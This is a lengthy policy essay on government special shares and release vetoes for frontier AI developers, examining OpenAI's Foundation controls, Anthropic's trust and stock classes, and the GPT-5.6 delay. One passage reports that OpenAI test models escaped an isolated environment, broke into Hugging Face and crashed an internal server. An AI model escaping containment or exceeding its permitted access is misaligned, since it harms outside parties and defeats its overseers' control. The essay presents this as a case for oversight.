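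| Technical partnerships and share transfers | Rapidus, as reported | Keep; define partnerships to include licences |
| Appointing directors | Rapidus | Rewrite to fit any trust or nonprofit that already appoints them |
| Copying weights abroad, including to a subsidiary | Neither | Add |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Neither | Add, if the state can define it |

The share could cover advice on protecting weights instead of trade actions. If a security agency then recommended that a developer keep its best weights on computers with no internet connection, the company would have to comply or persuade the agency to change its mind. This may be the most valuable power the share could give a state, since a veto alone does not prevent theft. It would also give officials a say in engineers' daily work, so the charter should limit it to the most capable models and a small number of measures.

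The Japanese rule on emergencies could also be useful. A developer that hid the theft of its weights, or gave the government false test results, could lose its standing permission to run models abroad and have to request permission for each transfer. The state would then have little involvement with an honest company. Detecting such deception would be the hard part. The seat on US Steel's board is a useful precedent for this, provided that the director understands what the engineers are reporting.

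A ten-year limit on a veto is reasonable for a steel mill, but few models will be worth protecting for that long. A veto over copying a particular model could end once others had published equally capable ones. The veto over moves abroad should probably last as long as the share does, because it would also protect models the company hasn't trained yet.

*Tools of Statecraft* prefers special shares to ordinary CFIUS conditions partly because they are flexible. A fixed rule forbids an act in all circumstances, whereas a consent requirement lets the company argue its case. Flexibility matters even more in AI, where a rule about a particular kind of model or chip may be out of date within a year. But flexibility also makes it easier for the government to ask for favours, and the Granite City affair suggests that it may ask in private.

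### Which agency should hold the share

Commerce is the obvious candidate. It already exercises the US Steel veto, administers export controls and has a centre that tests advanced AI models. But it must also promote American business, so it may be reluctant to delay a popular product. Lutnick's reported calls on Intel's behalf are another reason for caution.

The Treasury chairs CFIUS and knows how to review merger agreements, but it has much less experience judging what a model can do or how well a company protects its weights. It would also have a conflict of interest if it managed a financial stake in the same company, such as the 5% that OpenAI reportedly offered.

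The Defense Department has secure facilities, cleared staff and, in the National Security Agency, some of the government's best computer security experts, so it could probably judge the risk of theft better than Commerce could. But it also buys AI models. A developer negotiating a military contract might feel unable to refuse the department's terms while the department was also deciding whether the developer could open a data centre abroad. The department might also want a powerful model for itself and be slow to let anyone else have it.

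The Department of Energy is a less obvious choice, but its laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it has people who understand both classified work and large-scale computing. It has less experience reviewing company sales. If the government had obtained the share by offering a federal site or a power supply, the department might also be the developer's landlord, with an interest in keeping it as a tenant.

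An independent board could avoid most of these conflicts, especially with the Sanders bill's rules on members' investments and later jobs. It would have to hire experts and get them security clearances, which could take many months. Its independence would depend on whether the President could dismiss a member over an unwelcome decision. Japan's solution falls in between, because IPA holds the shares but answers to the ministry.

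For the next few years, Commerce is probably the best holder for vetoes over sales, relocation and copying weights abroad, as long as it has to consult Defense and Energy about security. An agency is also a better holder than the President personally, because the Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies but not to the President. Courts can generally review an agency's decisions under the Act, although they often defer on national security.

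The charter should also require the holder to answer in writing by a deadline, and treat silence as consent for routine requests. The US Steel clause that Techdirt quotes sets no deadline, so an official can block a decision by not replying. For an AI developer, the holder could publish each refusal with its reasons, leaving out technical details that would help a thief. Officials could still make threats by phone, but a company that thought a threat improper could insist on a written answer.

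## OpenAI: nonprofit control and the attorneys general

The federal government had leverage over US Steel because Nippon Steel needed its permission to buy the company. California and Delaware had similar leverage over OpenAI in 2025, when it wanted to reorganise and needed their attorneys general not to object. The states used that leverage to obtain 20 commitments on safety and control. They received no shares, but the commitments cover several decisions that a special share would cover, and a federal veto would have to be compatible with them.

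### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits everyone. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, has run the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation initially owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth about $140 billion, and its rights to further shares another $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

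The Foundation controls the Group through Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and a right to remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also lists acts that need the Foundation's written approval for as long as it holds Class N, including a merger, a sale of material assets or a change to the mission. Class N is much like a special share, except that its holder is a nonprofit and also chooses the board.

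Investors have one way to challenge the Foundation's control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the reorganisation, reports that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

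A bigger weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was at first the only Foundation director who was not also on the Group's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and only observes the Group's meetings. His appointment appears to meet a commitment to have a second such director within a year. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

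The reorganisation also made it harder to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Dismissal now requires two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to an expert witness for Elon Musk quoted in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). With eight such directors, three could block it. The Foundation could replace those three, but most of its own directors would be voting on their own seats or their colleagues'.

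A stock-market listing could change these arrangements. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026) knew of no amendments to the Group's charter up to September, and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights will survive the listing. Outsiders cannot check this while the filing is confidential.

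### What the two states obtained

The states' leverage came from charity law. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and a petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website cites case law that extends this power to nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After a review that lasted more than a year in Delaware, both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead, on terms that were largely the same in both states.

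Some of the terms govern how OpenAI runs itself. The Group must have the same mission as the Foundation, and on safety and security its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Most of the Group's directors must be independent, although the board itself judges who is. Both headquarters must stay in California unless this conflicts with the directors' other duties. The Group must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

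Other terms cover particular decisions. The table shows which of these need the Foundation's consent and which require advance notice to an attorney general.

| Decision | The Foundation | The attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Merger or other change of control | Must consent | 21 days' notice to both |
| Sale of material assets | Must consent | No notice listed |
| Change to the Group's mission | Must consent | 21 days' notice to both |
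| Weakening the Class N rights | Must consent | 21 days' notice to both |
| Moving a headquarters out of California | Consent assumed, but not on its list | 21 days' notice to California |
| Changing the safety committee's authority | Decides | Advance notice to California, no set period |
| Releasing a model | Its safety committee can halt it | No notice listed |
| Copying weights abroad | Not on its list | No notice listed |

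Nothing in the table gives an attorney general a right to refuse. During the 21-day notice period, the California attorney general's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. A notice that leaves out material facts does not start the 21-day period. If the attorney general still objects, the next step is to sue.

The two kinds of duty are also enforced differently. The Foundation's consent rights are in the Group's charter, so a merger without the Foundation's approval might be void. If OpenAI fails to give notice, California can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which has jurisdiction over disputes about the memorandum. The memorandum sets no penalties, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written agreement. The attorneys general can also sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission, for example by approving a merger that abandons it.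 According to the newsletter Obsolete, both offices reserved the right to go to court.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's most unusual power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. In September 2024 OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and let it delay launches until safety concerns were resolved (Fortune, 2024). The memorandum preserves this power and explicitly lets the committee halt a model even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee can therefore act on a concern that no test has measured, which avoids the difficulty of defining dangerous capabilities in advance.

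Under OpenAI's internal Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe to release, but the committee can intervene. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had at other times held models up by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in.

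The testimony shows that the power is real, but the two delays met no resistance, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a serious fight. The committee's right of approval comes from an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the Group. If the Group ignored the committee, the Foundation could sue or replace the Group's directors, but customers would already have the model by then. Most members of the Foundation's board, which would decide whether to sue, are also directors of the Group.

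A halt that lowered the Group's value by a tenth would also cost the Foundation about $14 billion on its shares. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27 staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The company resumed similar tests on July 7, after agents had crashed an internal server. A power to halt releases would not have helped, because the models were still in internal testing. The committee's remit includes model development, so it could have demanded safeguards, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee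 about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff to help oversee the company.

A government that wanted a similar power would benefit from copying the committee's discretion and adding information rights that begin during training. The federal government had no such rights over Astra, a model whose development OpenAI slowed in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily".

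### How close the states come to a special share

The Foundation holds something close to a special share, and the two states supervise the Foundation. The states have the most power over a change of control, because they get advance notice, documents and time to prepare a lawsuit. But the memorandum's notice clause covers only a change of control, so a buyer could avoid it by buying the laboratory, the code and the computing contracts as assets instead of buying the company. The Foundation would still have to consent if the assets were material.

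California gets notice if a headquarters leaves the state, but not if the training runs move elsewhere. The states depend on the committee to deal with dangerous models, and would have to show a court that its members had failed in their duty. No provision specifically addresses transfers of weights abroad. The Foundation can veto sales of material assets, but this veto, like the Rolls-Royce clause on sales, might not apply to a licence. The committee could perhaps treat a transfer as a security matter, but OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security".

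The attorneys general are well placed to judge whether a charity has kept its promises. They can demand documents, they know how to bring a case, and they don't answer to the President. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Their offices regularly handle consumer questions like these. Some are going beyond such questions. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena No. 26-0007* (2026), sent to OpenAI in August, includes intrusions into computers and networks in its definitions.

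The attorneys general are poorly placed to handle national security, however. A state lawyer would not normally see intelligence on which foreign service is trying to steal a model. An attorney general who acts for all of humanity could also reasonably welcome a plan to share a medical model with laboratories in China, while a federal security official might want to stop it. States also compete for employers. California's memorandum opens with OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue, and Obsolete notes reports that executives had talked of leaving the state if the reorganisation failed, although Altman said the company would not make that threat. The states should therefore remain guardians of the mission, and a federal agency should make decisions about model weights and foreign buyers.

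### Adding a federal veto

If Congress required OpenAI Group to issue one special share to the Commerce Department, the Group would need the department's consent before it sold itself, copied the weights of its best models abroad, or moved its training runs or legal home out of the country. The Group should be the issuer because it runs the business and would sign any merger agreement.

The share should give the government no power over the appointment of directors. A federal veto over appointments, like the one Japan reportedly has at Rapidus, would limit the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. Adding that veto by agreement would require the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to both attorneys general. A veto over sales would be easier to add, because the Foundation could still refuse any sale it disliked.

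The share should also require the federal holder's consent before the Foundation gives up its Class N stock. California's memorandum leaves the Foundation's board free to give up that stock, which could pass control of OpenAI to ordinary shareholders without a merger.

The veto could conflict with the mission. OpenAI has promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. If the project were in London, helping it might mean sending weights or code there. The Foundation might consider this its duty, but Commerce could forbid it. A charter that gave Commerce this veto should state the conflict, because investors and the attorneys general would otherwise discover it during an emergency.

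Suppose an American cloud company offers $1.5 trillion for OpenAI Group. CFIUS has no role because the buyer isn't foreign. The merger would cancel the Class N stock and leave the safety committee with no say over the business. The Foundation's directors want to accept because its 26% share of the price would be $390 billion, which could pay for a great deal of medical research. The California attorney general objects that the buyer's directors would be free to put profit ahead of safety. Commerce has no objection because the weights would stay in the United States.

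The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to the merger. The attorney general cannot veto the merger, so the state asks a court to block it, arguing that the directors are betraying the mission. If the judge agrees, the merger stops even though Commerce has consented, because Commerce's agreement not to use its veto does not excuse the Foundation from state charity law. If the judge disagrees, or the state asks too late, the merger can go ahead.

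If Commerce instead refused, the merger could not lawfully close while the refusal stood, even with the Foundation's approval and the attorney general's support. Commerce might refuse because the buyer plans to run the models in countries whose security Commerce distrusts. The company could ask a court to review the decision. A refusal by the Foundation would be just as final, even if Commerce wanted the merger in order to build a single national laboratory. Because a special share cannot force a sale, the government would need a new law to overrule the Foundation.

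To avoid delay, Commerce could receive the same documents as the attorneys general on the same day and answer within the same 21 days. The charter should also state that Commerce's consent does not replace anyone else's. Otherwise a company with federal approval might tell a state judge that the federal government had already settled the matter.

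## Anthropic: adding a state veto to trust and founder control

A federal veto would operate alongside two controlling shareholders at Anthropic, compared with one at OpenAI, the Foundation. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the founders control most other shareholder votes. Employees can overrule the trust on one board seat.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic 2026, closing announcement) at $83 each (Anthropic 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. They got a claim on future profits and almost no say in how the company is run.

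### Five classes of stock

The October prospectus from Anthropic sets out five classes of common stock, three of which carry no economic rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
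| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Classes F and T have one share each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company. The Class F share still gives them a majority of general votes, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

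### Class T is already a special share

Class T stock is in effect a privately held special share, but its powers are almost the opposite of the Rolls-Royce share's. The British minister can only veto decisions, whereas the trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors and has to rely on them to block anything.

The trust seems able to stop company decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes, only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise against a plan they dislike or replace the directors who support it. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, can refuse a merger outright.

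The trust does have rights to information. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter in force shortly before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, or before a majority of the shares changed hands. A government share could use the same model-transfer trigger but require consent instead of notice. The US Steel and Rapidus lists appear to lack such a trigger.

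Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, for terms of one year. Four of the five seats are filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security.

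Changing the trust normally requires the trustees to agree, along with the board or the other shareholders. But Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust also mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic gave no figures. The charter that loops read had no such override, and converting the Class T share into ordinary stock needed the trust's consent. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

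The listing may have changed who could use it. If the supermajority is a share of the general votes, nobody can reach it without the founders as long as they vote together. With the founders' support, a two-thirds majority would need only a third of the remaining votes, and an 85% majority would need 70% of them.

Older versions of the charter gave the trust less power. Its right to elect directors grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post based on documents from the State of Delaware, quotes one milestone, which was met when the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. Older versions also required either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors to approve certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement. On a board of seven,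 61% means five directors, so the trust's four could not have decided those matters alone. That rule had been removed by the time loops wrote.

### Is the trust too weak?

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026. But when Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the trust really elects a majority, the answer was "Kinda". Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any point by filling the seat.

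The listing placed a more lasting limit on the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article, says that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its attempt to remove the director without cause, and put the decision to an employee vote. This leaves the trust sure of only three seats, one short of a majority.

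A founder sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee but exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to help check the trust. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

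There is a reasonable case for the shareholder override. Without some check, five people who have no money at stake and pick their own successors would control a company that expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and notes that the founders helped choose the first ones. Only Shah remains of the original five, so the founders' role is now less of a concern. Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and gives that as its reason for the override.

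Mowshowitz's other complaint is that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the first trustees and now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Anthropic could reply that trustees choose directors and don't test models, and that its board has a safety and risk committee. The trust fills the board seats of both committee members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and is used to products that need a regulator's approval before sale. But neither is an AI researcher, so the complaint still seems fair. A government that wanted to judge Anthropic's models therefore could not rely on the trust for expertise and would need its own.

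### Adding a sixth class

Anthropic could issue one more share, Class G, to the Commerce Department, with no economic rights and no general vote. Anthropic would then need Commerce's consent to sell itself, to move its legal home abroad, to copy the weights of its best models to a foreign site, to release a model that meets an agreed definition of dangerous, or to change the rights of Class T or Class G.

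Unless Congress required the share, Anthropic's board would have to propose it as a charter amendment and the shareholders would have to approve it. The founders could therefore block it, as could the trust's directors if all four voted against it.

The table assumes that the board has all seven members, the founders vote as a block, and the trust must still agree to changes in its own share.

| Decision | Who must agree | Who can block it alone | Where deadlock could arise |
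|---|---|---|---|
| Selling Anthropic | A board majority, the founders and Commerce | The founders; Commerce | The company needs a buyer, and Commerce distrusts the only one |
| Moving the legal home abroad | A board majority, the founders and Commerce | The founders; Commerce | The trust wants to escape political pressure |
| Copying weights to a foreign site | Management and Commerce | The board; Commerce | The weights must move quickly and Commerce is slow |
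| Releasing a listed model | Management and Commerce | The board; Commerce | They disagree about whether the model is dangerous |
| Changing the rights of Class T | A board majority, the founders, the trust and Commerce | The founders; the trust; Commerce | One of them asks for a favour in return |

The trust can block only one of these decisions by itself. For the others, it depends on its directors, which matters most in a sale.

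**A takeover.** An American chipmaker offers $2 trillion for Anthropic, and the founders want to accept. The three directors they elected support the sale, and the designated director gives them the fourth vote they need. The trustees try to remove that director, but the nominating committee sends the question to the employees, many of whom own stock and would profit from the sale. They vote to keep the director. The board approves the merger by four votes to three, and the founders' 50.1% decides the shareholder vote. Because the buyer is American, there is no CFIUS review, so only Commerce can still save the trust, although it might prefer the chipmaker.

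A hostile bidder would have a much harder time. Someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general votes and could not elect any director whom the founders opposed. Once the founders have left and Class F has ended, a bidder could win the three seats that the trust doesn't fill, though slowly, because the board will by then be split into three groups that serve three-year terms. To get the other four seats, the bidder would have to target the trust, perhaps by using the shareholder override. Commerce could stop this if its veto covered every change to the trust's powers, including changes to the trust agreement. The veto should also cover a transfer of the Class T share. Anthropic has allowed for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission might acquire the share. The new holder would choose most of Anthropic's directors, though they would still have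 to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

Suppose the trust's directors believe that American officials are pushing Anthropic to weaken its safeguards, so they propose to reincorporate in Switzerland, and the founders agree. This is somewhat plausible, since Anthropic has already been in a dispute with the Department of War. Commerce would almost certainly refuse, and the company would stay. The share would have worked as the government intended, but the trust would see it as having kept the company under the pressure it was trying to escape.

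Copying weights is a more ordinary decision, but it can be urgent. If intruders got into the American data centre holding Anthropic's best model, the safest response might be to move the model to a prepared site in Canada that night. A rule that gave Commerce 21 days to answer would make theft of the model more likely.

Frazier finds no clear rule in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Class G would not supply one. Commerce could block a release that the company wanted, but it could not force a release that the directors had decided against, even to the military. The charter should at least name the officer who must ask for consent. Otherwise a model could be released because everyone thought someone else had asked.

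**A charter amendment.** After a few years, the definition of a dangerous model might cover systems that anyone can download. Anthropic, the founders and the trust all want to update it. Commerce has no objection but knows that the company is eager, so an official asks for better terms on a government contract before agreeing. The trust could likewise hold up a change that Commerce needed. Keeping technical definitions in a schedule that expires every two years would make such holdups harder, because a definition that nobody renewed would lapse, and Commerce would lose that part of its veto.

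### Protection or leverage

The takeover is the best argument for Class G. The trust's control of the board has a gap at the designated seat, and the shareholder override may be another. A public official with a veto could cover both, and would be harder for a buyer to win over with money than employees who hold stock.

But the trust exists partly because its founders didn't want ordinary pressures, including political pressure, to decide what happens to advanced AI. A government can apply political pressure without using its veto. If Anthropic needed Commerce's approval for three foreign data centres a year, an official could delay one request for a month while another department asked the company to drop a restriction on that department's use of Claude. The more often the company needs consent, the more chances officials have to do this. A veto over each copy of the weights could come up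 every week, whereas one over the sale of the company would come up perhaps once in a decade.

Sharing oversight might also make both the trust and Commerce less careful. Trustees who knew that Commerce would examine a sale might examine it less closely themselves, and Commerce might take the trust's silence as a sign that the mission was safe.

The government could avoid much of this by asking only for notice. It would learn about a planned model transfer when the trust did, and would then have to use its existing powers, such as export controls. Notice would be enough for a government that mainly lacked information, but it would not have stopped the sale to the chipmaker.

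### Rules for two veto holders

Restricting the veto to a short list of rare and serious acts, with standing permission for routine copying, is the simplest way to limit conflict. Commerce would have no say over anything else, including who becomes a trustee. The drawback is that lawyers will find a transaction the list doesn't mention.

The share should also not give Commerce a general power to compel action. If Commerce could order Anthropic to release a model or sign a contract, the trust's directors would have little left to decide. The trust would have little reason to object to one narrow exception, a duty to follow advice on protecting weights, because model theft would not serve the long-term benefit of humanity, however the trust interpreted it.

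Consulting the trustees first would take almost no extra effort. They would get each request on the same day as Commerce and have a week to give a written opinion. If Commerce disagreed, it would have to answer their points. Fontaine and Stubbs, at least, could discuss national security with officials on fairly equal terms. But Commerce could still ignore the opinion, and a week is too long in an emergency. The charter could let Anthropic move weights to a site approved in advance without waiting, as long as it told both Commerce and the trust within a day.

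An outside tie-breaker is the hardest to arrange. No government is likely to let a private arbitrator overrule it on national security, and few arbitrators could see the intelligence behind a refusal. However, a judge or a panel with security clearances could decide within ten days whether the act is on the list and whether Commerce followed the procedure. Such a review would stop an official from extending the veto to acts not on the list, but it would not help a company that thought a valid refusal was foolish.

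The charter also has to say what happens while a dispute is unresolved. Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls, so there is a case for letting a disputed release go ahead to a small group of customers. A disputed sale or transfer of the weights abroad should wait, because both are hard to undo.

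## Vetoing the release of a dangerous model

The American government has already delayed the release of one model simply by asking. In June 2026 it persuaded OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies for 13 days.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

The request came from two White House offices, one in charge of cyber security and the other of science policy, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials had been looking at the model for about a month by then. On June 24 Sam Altman discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

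OpenAI opened the limited preview on June 26. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The model became publicly available on July 9.

The reason reported in the press, from a source who spoke to Axios, was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, meaning that it rivalled Mythos, an Anthropic model that the government had already restricted. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level of hacking risk in its Preparedness Framework.

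The government's legal authority was weak. Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which did not exist yet. Under the order, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on AI models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

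Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model to clear a government access process. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate. Earlier that month, Commerce had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. OpenAI had also just filed for a stock-market listing and may not have wanted a public fight.

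OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" and said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but it may be becoming one. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

A special share would have added little to the government's power over GPT-5.6, because OpenAI did what officials asked, but it would have mattered more if OpenAI had refused. The share could also have protected OpenAI. The executive order gives nobody a right to sue, so OpenAI could not have gone to court if officials had extended the 30 days to 60. A charter that set a deadline and required refusals in writing would have given OpenAI terms to enforce. Without such a charter, the White House could deny that anyone had made a decision about GPT-5.6.

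### Defining a dangerous model

A release veto needs a list of dangerous capabilities and a test for each. The choice of test can decide whether the veto applies to a model. GPT-5.6, for example, would not have been covered by a charter limited to models that can break into a modern browser without help. It would probably have been covered by a charter that included any model about as good at hacking as Mythos, because OpenAI reported that the two performed similarly on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill.

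The result also depends on the settings the testers use. GPT-5.6 became better at hacking when it had more time to reason, and OpenAI sells an "ultra" mode that splits a job among several AI agents. The charter should therefore require tests at the most powerful setting that customers will be able to buy.

It should also require tests with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-5.6 rested partly on software that detects misuse and blocks dangerous answers. Such safeguards are a good reason for the state to consent to a release, but whether the company needs consent shouldn't depend on them, because the company can weaken them later.

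The executive order tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability, and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models it covers. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass, or to fall just short of the threshold. But investors couldn't tell which products the veto covered. The order also deals only with hacking, so the veto might not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A charter could publish the list of capabilities and keep only the test questions secret.

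### Who does the testing

The veto's usefulness depends on how well the government can test the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says one proposed release rule would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 suggests how much capacity that might take. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, for automated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A government laboratory with 1,000 such chips would need at least 29 days to repeat the work, almost all of the 30 days the order allows.

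Private testers could do some of the work. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, so some will soon have them. But a developer could choose a lenient one. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects auditors without standards or licences to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent. Government testing is even more practical under a special share, which covers only one company. If CAISI still needed help, Commerce could choose the auditor and the developer could pay.

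### What counts as a release

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and a model that can hack is already dangerous if it can reach the internet from inside the company. But a 30-day wait before any internal use would slow research and make faults harder to find. The charter could instead require the developer to notify the holder before using a model internally, and to get the holder's consent before connecting it to the open internet. Neither rule would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had decided to let OpenAI's models out. The holder would also need to hear about such failures within hours.

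A limited preview also gives outsiders access, but the developer can end it. Publishing the weights is much more serious because it is irreversible and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. The charter should always require consent to publish the weights of a model with a listed capability.

The charter should also specify when an updated model needs new consent. Otherwise, a developer could get consent for a modest model and then improve it in small steps. If the charter required a new request only when an update raised a test score by 5%, ten updates of 4% each would raise the score by 48% without requiring one. Each update should therefore be compared with the last version the government tested. Adding something like an ultra mode, or weakening the safeguards, should also require a new request, even if the weights stay the same.

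### Deadlines and silence

An early draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days with each model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If the government had held GPT-5.6 for 90 days from June 26, the model would have come out on September 24, when OpenAI was already working on Astra. The model's 13-day preview followed a month of government access, so a 14-day limit would have given the government less time than it had. Thirty days seems a reasonable compromise, with a limited preview possible in the meantime.

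Treating silence as consent suits routine requests, but here it could allow the release of a dangerous model because CAISI was short of staff. The default could instead depend on whether the company can undo the release. If CAISI had not responded by the deadline, the developer could offer the model from its own computers but could not publish the weights.

### Blocking powers in four bills

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let the government block a release, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. None has become law. Rep. Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House.

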